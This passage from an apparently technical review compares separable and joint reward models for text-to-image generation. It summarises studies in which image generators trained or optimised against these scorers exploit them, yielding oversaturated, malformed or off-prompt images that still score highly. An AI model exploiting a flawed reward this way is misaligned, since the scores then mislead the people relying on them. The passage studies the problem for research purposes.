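ImageReward scores the image and prompt jointly. It builds on BLIP, another image-and-text model, and uses cross-attention between image and text features (Hong, Kao and colleagues, *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). VQAScore gives a model the image and a yes/no question made from the prompt, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. DA Score and TIFA split the prompt into several questions. HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. Its developers collected 1.17 million human comparisons for it, according to *HPSv3* (2025).

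Published groupings don't always follow this division. *CARINOX* (Kasaei, Aghayari and colleagues, 2025) lists ImageReward with CLIPScore as "embedding-based", and *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) lists it as CLIP-based. Counting ImageReward as separable would hide part of the difference between the two forms.

An experiment in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) suggests that HPSv2 learned people's preferences mostly through its image encoder. Freezing the text encoder during training reduced accuracy on held-out choices only from 83.3 to 82.9 percent, while freezing the image encoder reduced it to 78.4 percent. The prompt vectors therefore hardly had to change. Training could reward attractive images without changing the prompt vectors by moving the images' vectors along a direction that all prompts share, and a generator could learn to exploit such a direction.

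### Agreement with human judgment

Kasaei and colleagues compared 12 metrics with human scores on T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark of prompts that combine objects, attributes and relations. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 1 means that the metric and people rank the images in the same order. The first three metrics are separable and the other three are joint.

| Prompts about | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPS | ImageReward | VQAScore | DA Score |
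|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Shape | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Texture | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Counting | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Position in 2D | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Position in 3D | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Several of these | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

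The results for colour fit the prediction well. The three separable metrics average 0.25, and the study's six joint metrics average 0.65. Four of the six split the prompt into parts, which may account for some of their advantage, but ImageReward and VQAScore take the whole prompt and still reach 0.58 and 0.68.

The other categories fit less well. On 2D position, both groups average 0.36, because most of the joint metrics are poor at it too. On counting, HPS does about as well as the joint metrics. The images also came from methods built on early versions of Stable Diffusion, whose mistakes are cruder than those of current generators.

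Kao and colleagues give more recent figures from MMRB2, a benchmark of 1,000 expert choices between images from newer generators. CLIPScore matched the experts' choices on 52.6 percent of pairs, ImageReward on 53.0, HPSv2 on 54.6, PickScore on 57.4 and HPSv3 on 59.4, where guessing would give 50. The ranking does not follow the form of the reward, and with 1,000 pairs the two-point gap between PickScore and HPSv3 could be chance. Joint reading can do much better, as Gemini 3 Flash reached 70.8 percent when shown both images at once. The experts' choices depend on appearance as well as composition, so these figures do not isolate the weakness on colour.

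### Reinforcement learning with HPSv2, a detector and a judge

Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps in each of four ways:

- with HPSv2, which is separable;
- with Grounding DINO, an object detector that looks for the things named in the prompt;
- with ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt;
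- with HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

The experiment tracked eight measures during training, including the three rewards themselves, PickScore, VQAScore and a score for aesthetics. It used versions of Janus-Pro with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Training with HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated pictures. The HPSv2 and aesthetic scores rose, while the detector and ORM scores fell. In the smaller generator, the measures began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Training with the detector or ORM instead produced simpler scenes centred on the named objects, and scores for aesthetics and human preference fell. Combining HPSv2 with the detector made training steadier, but the pictures were still oversaturated.

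GPT-4o then scored the trained generators' images on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some knowledge of the world. For example, a prompt asking for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| Reward used in training | Consistency with prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
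| HPSv2 | 41.6 | 47.5 | 65.3 |
| Grounding DINO | 44.5 | 51.7 | 54.4 |
| ORM | 44.2 | 58.0 | 59.8 |
| HPSv2 and Grounding DINO | 47.8 | 57.0 | 67.6 |

Only HPSv2 used alone lowered consistency with the prompt, and the drop was slight. In the 1-billion-parameter version, every reward raised all three scores, and HPSv2 raised consistency from 24.2 to 29.6. A weak generator probably makes many mistakes that even a crude reward can detect, so a reward that helps it can still harm a better generator.

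All four kinds of training left malformed objects in the pictures, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images and scored them. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but only one had a visible defect.

| Reward | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Defective image scored higher |
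|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward (a joint judge) | 86 | 92 | 24 |

HPSv2 never gave two images in a pair the same score, but its accuracy was close to chance. The detector and ORM gave most pairs identical scores, which provide no training signal in favor of the clean image. When their scores differed, they were right about three times in four.

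Limited expressivity does not explain these errors, which more likely come from the rewards' training data and image encoders. An extra limb can be spotted without reading the prompt, so "contains no malformed objects" is the same criterion for every prompt. For a fixed criterion like this, a separable scorer can represent any scores that a joint scorer can.

To address this, Hong and colleagues asked a vision-language model whether the image contained unrealistic artifacts, using an instruction they had optimized on about 200 images. The model picked the clean image in about 80 percent of the pairs. Training the larger generator with this score added to HPSv2, rather than with HPSv2 alone, raised realism from 47.5 to 66.1. It raised consistency with the prompt only from 41.6 to 42.6, still below the untrained generator's 43.4.

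### Optimizing the noise behind an image

A diffusion model generates an image from random noise. Noise optimization leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the noise z to raise the reward R:

z ← z + η∇R

The gradient ∇R gives the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Unlike best-of-n, gradient ascent can reach images the model would almost never produce by chance.

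Kasaei and colleagues optimized four rewards separately in this way, using the one-step generator SD-Turbo. The table gives scores from T2I-CompBench++'s automatic evaluators, where higher is better.

| Reward | Colour | Counting | Position in 2D | Position in 3D | Mean of eight categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| HPS | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
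| ImageReward | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| VQAScore | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| DA Score | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.53 |

HPS, the only separable reward, produced the best results on counting and on both kinds of position. It gained least on colour, but VQAScore gained almost as little. DA Score's large advantage on colour is partly an artefact, because the benchmark itself evaluates colours by asking an image model questions.

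HPS surprisingly helped with colour, even though its scores there had a correlation of just 0.22 with human scores. Perhaps many of SD-Turbo's images omitted an object. If a missing vase is added, it might be yellow, and a reward can encourage adding the vase without representing which colour belongs to which object.

CARINOX adds up all four rewards and optimizes five starting points. With this method, people's ratings of how well SD-Turbo's images matched their prompts rose from 0.46 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Kasaei and colleagues first had to limit the gradient of each reward, because VQAScore's gradient was on average about 16 times as large as that of HPS at the first step and would have dominated the sum. Without the limit, the right animals and fruit appeared in the right colours but looked waxy and unnatural. Even with the limit, a standard measure of distance from real photographs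 (lower is better) rose from 8.1 to 12.9.

*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that an existing optimizer, DNO, drifted towards oversaturated pictures with less detail when it optimized the separable rewards HPSv2 or PickScore. With Aesthetic Score as the reward, DNO turned "an image of a fly" into an attractive picture of something else. Aesthetic Score rates only the image, so it does not measure whether the picture matches the prompt.

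MIRA adds a penalty for moving away from the images the model would have produced from the original noise. People preferred MIRA's images to DNO's in 80.3 percent of comparisons when the reward was Aesthetic Score, and in 55.8 percent when it was HPSv2. The smaller margin could mean that a reward that depends on the prompt is harder to exploit, but the HPSv2 test also used a larger generator and different prompts. Zhai and colleagues did not test a joint reward.

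### Accuracy and breakdown

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that rewards that predict human preferences poorly are the easiest to exploit. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards at once and had GPT-4o check for signs of breakdown every 100 steps.

At step 200, oversaturation and vertical stripes appeared in the images, and GPT-4o attributed them to HPS. Ba and colleagues removed HPS and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. At step 600, they removed CLIP similarity because the images were blurred and pixelated. The other two rewards, ICT and HP, remained stable until at least step 800.

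ICT and HP predicted about 88 percent of human choices, compared with 73 percent for HPS and 60 percent for CLIP, which supports the argument. The group that developed ICT and HP also developed one of the two test datasets. But of the two rewards that broke down, the less accurate one lasted longer, so accuracy cannot be the only factor.

### PickScore and HPSv3 on one generator

Kao and colleagues' experiment comes closest to comparing the two forms under equal optimization pressure. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by reinforcement learning with PickScore, which is separable, and with HPSv3, which is joint. The algorithm, Flow-GRPO, adapts GRPO to image generators.

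They also trained it with their own joint reward, AutoRubric-T2I. Gemini 3 Flash looked at pairs of images that people had compared and wrote criteria to explain their choices. A logistic regression on 256 pairs then selected 20 criteria and gave each a weight wⱼ. During training, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B estimates the probability pⱼ that an image meets criterion j, and the reward is Σ wⱼpⱼ.

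The table gives the change from the untrained generator on the benchmark UniGenBench++, in percentage points, averaged over its short and long prompts.

| Reward | Style | Attributes | Relations | Layout | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | −3.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +0.2 |
| HPSv3 | −7.7 | −1.8 | −0.1 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| AutoRubric-T2I, from PickScore's data | +2.3 | +1.7 | +2.6 | +1.8 | +2.6 |
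| AutoRubric-T2I, from HPSv3's data | +0.7 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.8 | +2.3 |

Optimizing for PickScore damaged style and slightly improved attributes, relations and layout, which is nearly the reverse of the predicted pattern. Optimizing for HPSv3 gave worse results than PickScore in all four categories. Style here means matching the style the prompt asks for, so a reward that favours one polished look would lower it.

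On a second benchmark, TIIF, both rewards improved the overall score, PickScore by 3.2 points and HPSv3 by 2.6. PickScore again did better on relations, raising the score by 1.5 points while HPSv3 lowered it by 1.9. HPSv3 raised the style score from 70.0 to 76.7 on short prompts but lowered it from 63.3 to 56.7 on long ones.

In one of Kao and colleagues' examples, the prompt described a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. After 500 training steps, the generator added a person who wasn't in the prompt, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. A joint reward can use the whole prompt when it scores an image, but it may have learned from human choices that pictures of people tend to win.

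PickScore gained more on relations in TIIF, but AutoRubric-T2I had larger overall gains on both benchmarks and did better in all four of the UniGenBench++ categories above. In a test with 30 people and 20 prompts, participants chose between AutoRubric-T2I's images and those from the untrained generator, a generator trained on a single-score reward and one trained on simpler rules. They preferred AutoRubric-T2I's images 44.8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Joint reading cannot be the whole reason for the improvement, since HPSv3 is joint too. Separate criteria probably helped, and the newer model that judges them may have too.

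The improvement requires much more computation. Kao and colleagues estimate that scoring an image takes 5.1 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations with the 20 criteria, 2.4 × 10¹³ with a single-score reward built on a vision-language model, and 1.5 × 10¹¹ with one built on CLIP. The rubric therefore takes about 3,400 times as much computation per image as the CLIP reward, which is separable.

They also found that PickScore gave the generator's images very similar scores, while HPSv3's scores varied widely. Flow-GRPO, like GRPO, amplifies small score differences such as PickScore's, whether or not they reflect real differences in quality.

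### Form or training target

The task a reward was trained on seems to explain these failures better than the reward's form does. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, and ORM was trained to judge whether an image fits its prompt. HPSv2 and HPSv3 were trained to predict which of two images people prefer.

| | Learned to match text and image | Learned human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | CLIP: better match, lower preference scores, blurring | HPSv2: vivid colours, oversaturation, weaker match |
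| Joint | ORM: better match, simpler scenes, lower preference scores | HPSv3: polished look, unrequested people, requested styles lost |

The entry for CLIP comes from a run in which Ba and colleagues optimized only CLIP similarity. After 400 steps, CLIP similarity had risen by 7.3 percent, while HPS had fallen by 2.8 percent and HP by 4.4 percent. Optimizing ORM had similar side effects, although ORM processes the image and prompt together.

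The best evidence that separable scoring hurts performance is the gap on colour between joint and separable metrics. But that gap was measured on fixed images, and the two kinds of metric also differ in size, age and training data. Those differences usually favour the joint model, yet HPSv3, a joint metric built on a 7-billion-parameter model, had no advantage over PickScore on relations and layout.

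The method of optimization can also differ between the forms. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) notes that rewards that generate text are often impractical to differentiate, so developers tend to use them with reinforcement learning, while CLIP-based rewards can also be optimized directly by gradient. Following the gradient may expose a reward's errors sooner. Joint reading does not itself prevent differentiation, since Kasaei and colleagues computed gradients for VQAScore and ImageReward.

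A few comparisons remove some of these differences. *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) trained CLIP-based and BLIP-based rewards on the same preference data, and the BLIP-based reward was more accurate, but the underlying models still differed. Kang and colleagues kept the underlying model the same by adding a small joint network to a frozen CLIP, but that network was trained on extra examples. Neither comparison tested the two rewards by optimizing a generator against them.

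BLIP would allow a closer test, because its pretraining includes one task with separate image and text vectors and another with cross-attention. A researcher could fine-tune a scorer of each kind on the same human choices, optimize the same generator against each, and have people rate colours, counts, positions and style separately. The prompts should include pairs with the colours swapped, such as "a red book and a yellow vase" and "a yellow book and a red vase", so that an improvement in including both objects is not mistaken for an improvement in giving each object the right colour.
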